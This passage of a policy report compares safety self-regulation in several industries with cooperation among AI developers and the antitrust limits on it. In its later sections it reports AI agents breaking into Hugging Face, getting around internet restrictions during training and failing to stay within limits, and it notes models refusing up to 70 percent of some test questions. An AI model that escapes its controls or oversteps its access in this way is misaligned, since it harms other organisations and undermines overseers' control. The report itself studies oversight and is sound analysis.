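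In 2016 the National Academies called for an independent safety organisation with no role in lobbying. They suggested that the Center could become that organisation, with compulsory membership for companies working in the Gulf, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* that he would love everyone to be a member, but that outsiders could already use its tools. Outsiders could indeed use its guidance, but the Center could not expel companies that had never joined, and the most careless operators had the least reason to join.

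*Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green, 2015), an article published by API, highlights "three zeroes" from the Center's first performance report: in 2013, members working in the Gulf had no deaths, no loss of well control and no spill of 10,000 gallons or more. But the industry had also gone many years before 2010 without a blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, so one good year is weak evidence about the risk of another such disaster.

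Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading good practice, but says it failed to gather enough data to assess the industry's performance. The regulator, BSEE, also had doubts about the audits. Its *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis* asked for auditors to spend less time on how a company had designed its safety system and more on whether the system worked. BSEE's *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs* (2024), which covers audits from late 2020 to late 2023, still recommended rule changes to close gaps in performance.

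Oil companies found it easier to cooperate on cleaning up. Within months of the disaster, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips committed $1 billion to a joint company that would keep equipment ready to cap a runaway well. Such equipment can reduce the harm from a blowout but does not make one less likely. The government soon began refusing deepwater drilling permits to companies that could not show they had access to it, so each company needed it to keep drilling in deep water. Sharing the equipment was much cheaper than buying it separately, and no company had to let a rival inspect its rigs.

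### How airlines share their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

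The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and others. It asked NASA to run it, because few pilots would confess their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, and the FAA may not use the report itself as evidence. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

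Airlines later added their own programmes. They analyse recordings from routine flights to find problems such as runways where crews often approach too fast. Employees can also report mistakes to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. Since 2007 a shared system run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has combined this information from many airlines. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot look up a particular competitor. Participants agree not to use the data to punish anyone or to win customers.

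Airlines cooperate readily even though they gain passengers when a competitor has a minor crash. An airline gives up very little by sharing a report, and in return it receives thousands of reports about the aircraft and airports it uses itself, so it benefits even if it cares nothing for its rivals. The main obstacle to sharing was fear of punishment and embarrassment, which confidentiality largely removed. Sharing reports is much closer to a coordination game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

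A team of airlines, manufacturers and government agencies set out in the late 1990s to cut the American fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. It later reported that the risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen by 83 percent. Better cockpit warning systems, more reliable aircraft and improved training all contributed, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from sharing data.

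Shared data also prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later found records of 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The records showed the danger before the collision, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

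Simpson and colleagues draw four of their eight lessons for AI from aviation. They argue that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' expertise to address new risks without burdening the companies excessively. They address their recommendations to national regulators as well as industry groups, which fits the history of the airlines. Airlines created their reporting system with help from the FAA, which gave up some of its power to punish so that people would report problems.

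AI developers could copy much of this. A neutral organisation could collect reports of models that deceived their testers or broke out of a test environment, remove the names and warn the other developers. A regulator could promise not to use an honest report against the company that made it. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, though, because five developers could probably guess whose model a report described. A report about a common type of Boeing could have come from any of a dozen airlines. AI developers would therefore need to trust one another, or at least the organisation collecting the reports, more than airlines do.

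### Tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had just reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice caused cancer, and the companies' share prices had fallen. The executives hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, to help them respond together.

On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to put people's health above every other consideration and to fund research jointly. The research committee they created supported some real science, but it also helped them claim for decades that the case against smoking was unproven. Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, described the strategy in a 1969 document with the words "Doubt is our product."

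In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. She found that they had a "gentleman's agreement" not to conduct certain research on smoking and health in their own laboratories. In 1970 R.J. Reynolds closed a laboratory where scientists had been studying the effects of smoke on animals, after its competitor Philip Morris complained about the work. Philip Morris was meanwhile having similar research done in Germany. So the companies did police one another, with some cheating, but they did it to suppress research on the dangers of smoking.

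The tobacco companies did share exposure, because if one had admitted that cigarettes cause cancer, smokers could have used the admission in lawsuits against all of them. A company that advertised a much safer cigarette would have implied that its competitors' cigarettes and its own older brands were dangerous. The companies could not remove the danger without giving up most of what they sold, and concealing it was far cheaper.

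Liggett, a small member of the group, had stayed out of the 1954 statement and broke with the other companies in the 1990s. It was in poor financial shape and had less to lose. In 1997 it settled with a group of states, acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and handed over internal documents. The following year the largest companies, which had cooperated for more than forty years, agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to close their joint research and lobbying organisations.

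### A lawsuit that ended early

While nuclear companies were building INPO, they also cooperated to limit what the public learned by pressing for a settlement of the lawsuit over Three Mile Island. General Public Utilities was claiming $4 billion from Babcock & Wilcox for failing to warn it about a similar incident at Davis-Besse. In early 1978, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had recommended that the company tell operators not to cut off emergency cooling water too soon.

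The trial began in late 1982. Other companies owned reactors from the same manufacturer, and many more employed operators with similar training, so they could expect awkward questions about their own plants. The parties settled in January 1983 for about $37 million in discounts on the manufacturer's goods and services, less than 1 percent of the original claim.

The testimony already given in open court remained on the record after the settlement, and the NRC's staff reviewed the trial record before deciding whether the plant's undamaged reactor could restart. But the settlement prevented a verdict, which might have established who was responsible and why. Utilities that were beginning to speak frankly with each other in INPO's closed meetings were unwilling to do so in public. They may have seen no contradiction, since both practices protected the industry.

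### The warning to OceanGate

In March 2018 more than three dozen specialists in crewed submersibles signed a letter to Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, which planned to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. They were alarmed that he did not intend to have an independent body certify his new vessel. They warned that his experimental approach could have "serious consequences for everyone in the industry" and urged him to let outside experts witness the vessel's tests.

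Rush told Will Kohnen, the chair of the committee that had drafted the letter, that the industry's standards were stifling innovation. OceanGate went ahead without certification. In June 2023 its submersible, the Titan, imploded on the way down to the wreck, killing Rush and four others.

The specialists knew they shared a fate with OceanGate, identified the danger five years before the accident and proposed a sensible remedy. They had no way to make Rush accept it. They did not control his insurance or his access to the sea, and the Titan dived in international waters, where no government had required certification. They could have published the letter to warn his customers, but that might have frightened their own. The letter became widely known only while rescuers were searching for the Titan.

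### What decided the outcome

The number of firms affects how easily they cooperate, but not what they cooperate to do. The cigarette industry had only about six large companies, which made it easier for them to agree on a story and notice when one of them departed from it. The small number of frontier AI developers is therefore an advantage only if something else pushes them towards safety.

Firms' incentive to prevent harm depends partly on whether it hurts them directly or only after people find out about it. An airline cannot conceal a crash, so it has to prevent one. Smokers fell ill decades after they started, and no case of cancer could be traced with certainty to a brand, so cigarette companies could protect themselves by disputing the science. King and Lenox argue that fishermen who take too many fish reduce their own catch, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through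 its reputation, which a trade association can repair without reducing the pollution. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter published by the National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

AI developers could face both kinds of harm. They could hide an internal test showing that a system was able to shut down a power grid, but not an actual shutdown. They might also disagree in good faith about what the test meant, which would make a joint campaign to create doubt easier to start and harder to recognise.

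Outsiders with information and power can discourage concealment. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to impose penalties, and note that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The table compares the industries on these points. The exposure entries are rough judgements, because only some of these industries have share-price studies.

| Industry | Shared exposure | Number of firms | Inspection | Penalties | Outside regulator | Result |
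|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power after 1979 | High, since one accident could bring new rules for all | 45 operators in 1995, 25 by 2012 | Regular visits by INPO | Embarrassment, possible loss of insurance | Can close a plant | Much more reliable plants, though INPO's share of the credit is uncertain |
| Chemicals, 1989–2001 | High after Bhopal, then very low | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 were members | Companies graded themselves | Expulsion possible but unused | Enforced the law, but not the programme's codes | Less spillover, no reduction in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
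| Offshore oil after 2010 | High at first, when deepwater drilling stopped | Dozens of operators and many contractors | Outside audits every three years | Few within the Center, which companies need not join | Can refuse permits | Better safety systems and clean-up equipment, but too little data to judge |
| American airlines | Losses from a rival's major crash, gains from a minor one | Dozens | Shared flight data and confidential reports | Reduced for people who report their own mistakes | Can ground an airline | Far fewer deaths, partly through shared data |
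| Tobacco, 1953–1998 | High, since one admission could be used against all | About six large companies | None for safety, though rivals watched for unwelcome research | Complaints from rivals | Little power over the product until 2009 | Decades of organised doubt |
| Crewed submersibles in 2018 | High, according to the specialists | A small number | Voluntary certification | None | None that required certification of the Titan | OceanGate ignored the warning and five people died |

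## What AI developers have done together so far

The leading AI companies have signed several joint statements, shared some warnings and tested a few of one another's models, none of which required them to give up much. When a company has made a larger sacrifice, such as stopping training, it has acted alone and usually after an incident of its own.

How much companies give up for a joint step is a useful guide to how serious it is, because a company would sign a declaration that required nothing of it whether or not it feared its rivals' accidents. It also matters who can check that a company has kept its word, because many players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments broke their pledges.

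### Warnings and cross-tests

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body focused on the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports, for example on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, partly paid for by philanthropists.

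In March 2025 the Forum's six members agreed to share information about attempts to misuse models, new abilities that could threaten public safety, and flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards. A member gives up little by reporting a flaw and may hear about several others in return, much as airlines do when they pool reports of pilots' mistakes. But members share this information in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much they exchange or whether anyone acts on it. A member could withhold its most alarming discovery and the others might never know, because the Forum has no inspectors like INPO's.

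In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the testers, and both published their results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic thought OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with dangerous requests too readily, but it judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models.

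This was the closest AI developers had come to inspecting one another. Neither company could easily dismiss the results, since the testers build such systems themselves. But the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a release, and neither company learned how the other decides that a model is safe enough to sell. The companies also remained fierce competitors. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the events were unrelated.

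### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on how to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Its title is close to that of "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter from AI company staff. A staff letter doesn't commit an employer to anything, but AI companies compete hard for researchers, and some researchers were leaving. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic a few days before the essay appeared, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

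According to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei proposed that each leading company give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including an office, a badge and a company laptop. Amodei also proposed that the companies agree, with help from democratic governments, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress.

Amodei wanted those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones too. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to get. He expected testing models before release to be harder to agree on, a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves to be harder still, and a general slowdown or pause to be the hardest.

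Amodei argued that a speed limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could make everyone much safer. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. If a limit slowed everyone equally, no developer would fall behind the others. But each developer would need to know that the others were complying, and a training run inside a data centre is harder to observe than a missile silo.

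Several competitors replied within days. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. He said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August, The National reports, so he may not have been able to promise much on Google's behalf.

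ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also mentioned that Meta had held back its own model.

Five leaders discussed slowing down, and two of them made specific promises. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI followed almost at once. This looks like the start of the tipping process in the five-developer model, where two firms' commitment persuades a third to join. Huamani and Chan do not report a matching pledge from any other company.

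Embedded evaluators could pose a risk to a company because they would see its trade secrets and mistakes. Unlike INPO's inspectors, they would be on site all the time, and it is harder to stage good behavior for a colleague who is there every day than for an occasional visitor.

The evaluators' value depends on what they can do when they find a problem. Huamani and Chan quote Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who said such access is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments. If a company can choose its evaluators, decide what they see and end the arrangement when it likes, the evaluators have even less power than INPO had at Peach Bottom.

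### Who paused

Every pause in 2026 was one company's decision about its own systems. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

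OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access during training. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

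These were probably the most expensive safety measures that AI developers took that year, but they can be explained without shared exposure. In the five-developer model, a company gains by preventing its own catastrophe even if none of its rivals is careful. OpenAI had just seen its agents attack another company, so it had a good reason to stop regardless of what Google and Anthropic were doing.

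Its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra, but restricted access at first. Neither company broke a promise, because none of the developers had agreed to wait for the others, and Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a halt to new models. But a company that pauses alone can expect its competitors to use the time to advance their own models.

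OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety efforts, according to Huamani and Chan. The delay could be a real sacrifice, because the company needs a lot of money for computing. But it might also have been a bad time to sell shares, since OpenAI would have had to explain to investors why its agents kept escaping.

### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted a public-private partnership, or a self-regulatory body under federal oversight similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would have to hire first-rate engineers and pay for large-scale computing.

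FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, using the industry's own money and expertise. It writes rules for them, examines their books and can fine or expel them. By law, a firm that sells shares to the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and must approve its rules.

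On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

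*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order to provide it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

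FINRA's strongest penalty is expulsion, which can force a broker to close. Without the federal part of the plan, the Authority would have no equivalent, because an AI developer could leave and keep selling its models. In this respect the plan looks more like Responsible Care than FINRA. The founders could make membership more valuable, for instance by persuading large customers or insurers to require it, as NEIL does with INPO.

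Testing before release would still improve on what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, because a bad result could come early enough to affect the release. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards. He said OpenAI would build a voluntary scheme "with or without government support". If the government never provides that support, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to decide whether to give the Authority real power over themselves.

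### Promises to governments

More companies have made promises to governments than have joined the planned Authority. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to identify the risks of their systems and set thresholds beyond which those risks would be too high. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

Fortune (2024) pointed out that the agreement had no legal force, named no specific thresholds and did not bind competitors that had not joined. The companies had also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the summit's programme left out any follow-up on that promise. The governments that had obtained the promises therefore gave up an obvious chance to check whether the companies had kept them.

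#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so all five leading American developers take part. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them.

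Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it planned to monitor its models, including how to stop them from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for these controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim to have" an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

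The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether Meta has an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good. Each company hires its own auditor and appoints its own board committee, and the White House statement does not name a common standard for them to apply. If each company writes its own standard, an auditor could truthfully certify that a company follows weak rules. In the chemical industry, certifying companies' management systems had no measurable effect on their accidents or emissions.

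The accord also lacks the threat of strict regulation, since Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI. A company that misses the deadline may therefore face only bad publicity.

By 1 August, the administration had also finished a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them, and that the White House would not say whether it would publish the text. Without the text, companies left out of the briefing could have struggled to decide whether to join.

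#### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron of France met, partly by video, with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. Ten companies and six countries signed the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, and the countries are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

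The French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* in 2026. Its signatories stated a version of the community of fate when they agreed that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks".

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down. With governments and researchers, they will build a common framework for evaluating models and put the non-sensitive results in a public repository. They also agreed to improve early warnings about serious incidents.

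The French communiqué sets no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews (2026) notes. Stanciuc adds that there are no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic already published reports on their models' abilities and risks and had promised in September to admit evaluators, so the new text probably required little more of them.

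The public repository could be the most useful part. If customers could compare independent test results, a careful developer might avoid some of the blame for a careless one's failures. The governments also agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. A clear liability rule could change what a developer stands to lose far more than a voluntary declaration can.

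King Charles III presented a set of principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attending. Under the principles, The National reported, developers and the companies that use their systems should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are not meant to shape regulation, so a company risks little by supporting them.

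### The encryption warnings

In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies published an open letter in which they urged governments and technology companies to act at once on AI-assisted cyberattacks (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026).

Late on 2 December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle issued a more specific warning in a joint statement on social media. Earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking agency, had announced that leading AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption systems in current use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the companies as saying they "strongly support" the government's guidance to adopt post-quantum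 cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Some versions of the statement also listed SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Official statements left it unclear how urgent the threat was. The NSA called it "significant", but said in a second statement, issued with two other government offices, that recent advances did not "present an immediate and widespread threat". Cyprus Mail's *Tech giants issue urgent warning over AI threat to encrypted data* (2026) reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on "a big deal" that he could not yet fully explain.

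On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They are restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

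This is a better example of cooperation than most of the declarations. Two rivals found similar weaknesses, reported them and coordinated what to disclose, although either could have rushed to announce the discovery first. Moving their systems early will take resources. Outside experts can often see which kind of encryption a public website uses. Moving early also protects each company's own data, so each has a good reason to do it even if its rivals are slow.

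Like the tobacco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping secrets, but with better reason, since publishing the methods could help attackers. They also warned the public that the weaknesses exist. Customers still have to trust the two companies and a government agency about how serious the weaknesses are.

The two companies were less willing to slow down. The NSA asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), but they appear to be continuing. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote.

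This is the argument that somebody else will do it anyway, and there is some evidence for it here, because two companies made similar discoveries independently. Whether an adversary could do the same depends on how far behind its models are, which is not clear from the statement. The argument also fits poorly with what Amodei and Altman wrote in September, when both accepted that going somewhat slower was worth the drawbacks.

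### What each step costs

The table lists the main joint steps and the pledges on evaluators, which the two companies made separately. The costs are rough judgements.

| Step | AI developers taking part | Cost to a company | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Low | Other members, in part |
| Cross-testing, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Low, apart from some embarrassment | The rival that runs the tests |
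| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Possibly high, since outsiders see secrets | The evaluators, if they are free to report |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Low to moderate | An auditor and board committee that the company chooses |
| Paris Call | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others | Low without shared limits | Independent experts, without power to punish |
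| Encryption statement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Nothing to sign, moderate to carry out | Outside experts, in part |
| Standards Authority, planned | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Depends on its powers | Certified auditors, if it launches |
| Joint pause | None | High | Nobody yet |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in every row except the last. They would probably also lose more than Google or Meta if the AI market collapsed. This fits the idea that greater exposure makes firms more willing to cooperate. But there are only five leading American developers, and these two differ from the others in ways besides exposure.

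### Why the companies acted

A company may cooperate on safety because it fears a catastrophe, new laws or the loss of its customers' trust, or because it hopes to gain an advantage. It may have all these motives at once, and executives tend to mention the most respectable one.

Lehane said that it was "better to try to work together to prioritize safety" because AI had "entered a different phase". Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for several weeks. Those weeks followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that the incidents made developers take pacing more seriously than forecasts of disaster had. Many of the people who run these companies had warned about catastrophe for years without slowing down. The nuclear industry also organised after an accident, but AI developers have begun to organise after much milder incidents.

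Fear of federal regulation only partly explains the planned Authority. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and the three founders wanted federal oversight before they settled for a voluntary body, so they were probably not just trying to keep the government away. But senators from both parties were proposing new forms of oversight, and companies that expect to be regulated eventually may want to help write the rules.

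Losing trust would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public. The wish to protect that trust fits the kind of steps they chose. A declaration signed in front of a president reassures investors whether or not it prevents an accident, whereas sharing a flaw privately through the Frontier Model Forum wins a company no credit. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as public relations, since the company gave up revenue and drew attention to a faulty model. But another break-in would have damaged its reputation more than a cancelled release.

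Smaller competitors suspect that the large developers are cooperating to gain an advantage. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and he opposed Amodei's idea of giving them a waiver from competition law. His company still signed the Paris Call two months later, so he evidently doesn't object to every safety commitment. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the dispute about the rules is "over who writes them". Three large companies could well write rules that are useful for safety but hard for a small company to afford.

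The companies seem to have acted more in response to their own incidents than out of fear of their rivals' incidents. They took demanding precautions after their own agents escaped, but so far they have cooperated with rivals mainly when it required little of them. The embedded evaluators may be an exception, if OpenAI and Anthropic give them real access and keep them when they become inconvenient.

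### Who stayed out

Google, Meta and xAI did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China. Meta and xAI have joined the White House accord, but the reports about the Standards Authority name only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as its founders. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, signed the accord two weeks after calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible". Nvidia sells chips to most of the developers, so it could lose sales if they slowed down.

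No Chinese developer has joined any of the 2026 agreements in the table. But the Chinese company Zhipu was among the 16 that signed in Seoul in 2024, according to Nordot. Chinese developers would find it difficult to join an accord with the White House or an authority run by their American competitors. Amodei has also pushed for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so his calls for a joint slowdown may sound to them like another way to hold them back.

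An agreement can still be worthwhile if some developers stay out, though it achieves less. In the five-developer model with shared exposure of 1, if four developers agree to take care and the fifth remains careless, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year falls from 41.0 to 17.0 percent. This is worth 24.0 to each developer, compared with 31.3 if all five join and 17.2 if two stay out and remain careless. With one or two outsiders, the members still benefit from acting together as long as care costs each of them less than the corresponding gain.

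Companies that stay out get the same protection without contributing, and a company that already distrusts its partners may use the outsiders' success as an excuse to leave.

The problem is similar in a race. In the earlier example, four careful developers lose out to a careless fifth, but they would do even worse if they all became careless too. Waiting for every competitor to agree before acting could therefore be much worse than starting with four. But the careful four have to accept a higher chance of losing, and the White House has said repeatedly that it does not want to lose to China.

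How much the leaders could slow down also depends on how far behind the outsiders are. If an outsider is a year behind, the leaders could slow down a little without losing to it. But it would catch up if they slowed for long enough, and they would then have to decide whether to continue the slowdown. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory, but that the necessary coordination between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" at present.

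Another difficulty is that some developers let people download their models. A developer can correct a dangerous fault in a model or switch it off if the model runs only on its own computers, but not once others have copied it. Another company can also remove the safeguards and build on the model without signing any agreement. This problem applies to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but also to some developers that have joined such agreements. Mistral has published many of its models and signed the Paris Call, which promises a way to shut systems down, but it can keep that promise only for models running on its own computers.

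## How far competition law lets rivals cooperate on safety

Even if every leading AI developer wanted to slow down together, an agreement to do so might be illegal. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, stops rivals from agreeing to give customers less. If all five bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes scarce and expensive, and customers have nowhere else to buy it. A competition authority could see a joint slowdown in AI similarly, because the developers would spend less on computing and worry less about losing customers to one another, whatever their reasons for agreeing.

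A developer that slows down alone breaks no competition law, but it loses ground to rivals that keep going. An agreement among rivals to slow down together would keep that loss to a minimum, but it is suspect under competition law.

### The American tests

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of identifying them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, considers how each would apply to an agreement to slow AI development.

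Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this category. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save an agreement to slow development if a court put it in the same category.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Suppose five developers agree to hold back each new model for 60 days while a shared laboratory tests it. A challenger would begin by showing that customers wait longer for better models. The developers might reply that customers can compare test results and choose a model with more confidence. The challenger could still win by showing that the developers could have published test results without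 agreeing on release dates.

The developers could not win by arguing that competition makes them reckless. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price bidding would tempt engineers to design cheap and dangerous structures. The Court accepted that competition might sometimes have bad results, but it held that judges may consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. It said that people who think competition itself is dangerous should take their case to Congress.

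*Racing to the Precipice* and similar models find that rivals who compete harder take more risks, which is roughly the engineers' argument in mathematical form. A court could accept this finding and still rule against the developers.

In 1990 the Court also ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants and had refused new cases until the city paid them more. It held that the boycott was illegal per se, even though higher pay might well have improved the defence their clients received.

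A company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused. Executives can also go to prison for up to ten years, although prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for obvious cartels. Given these penalties, a company's lawyers might advise against even a conversation that is probably legal.

### European law

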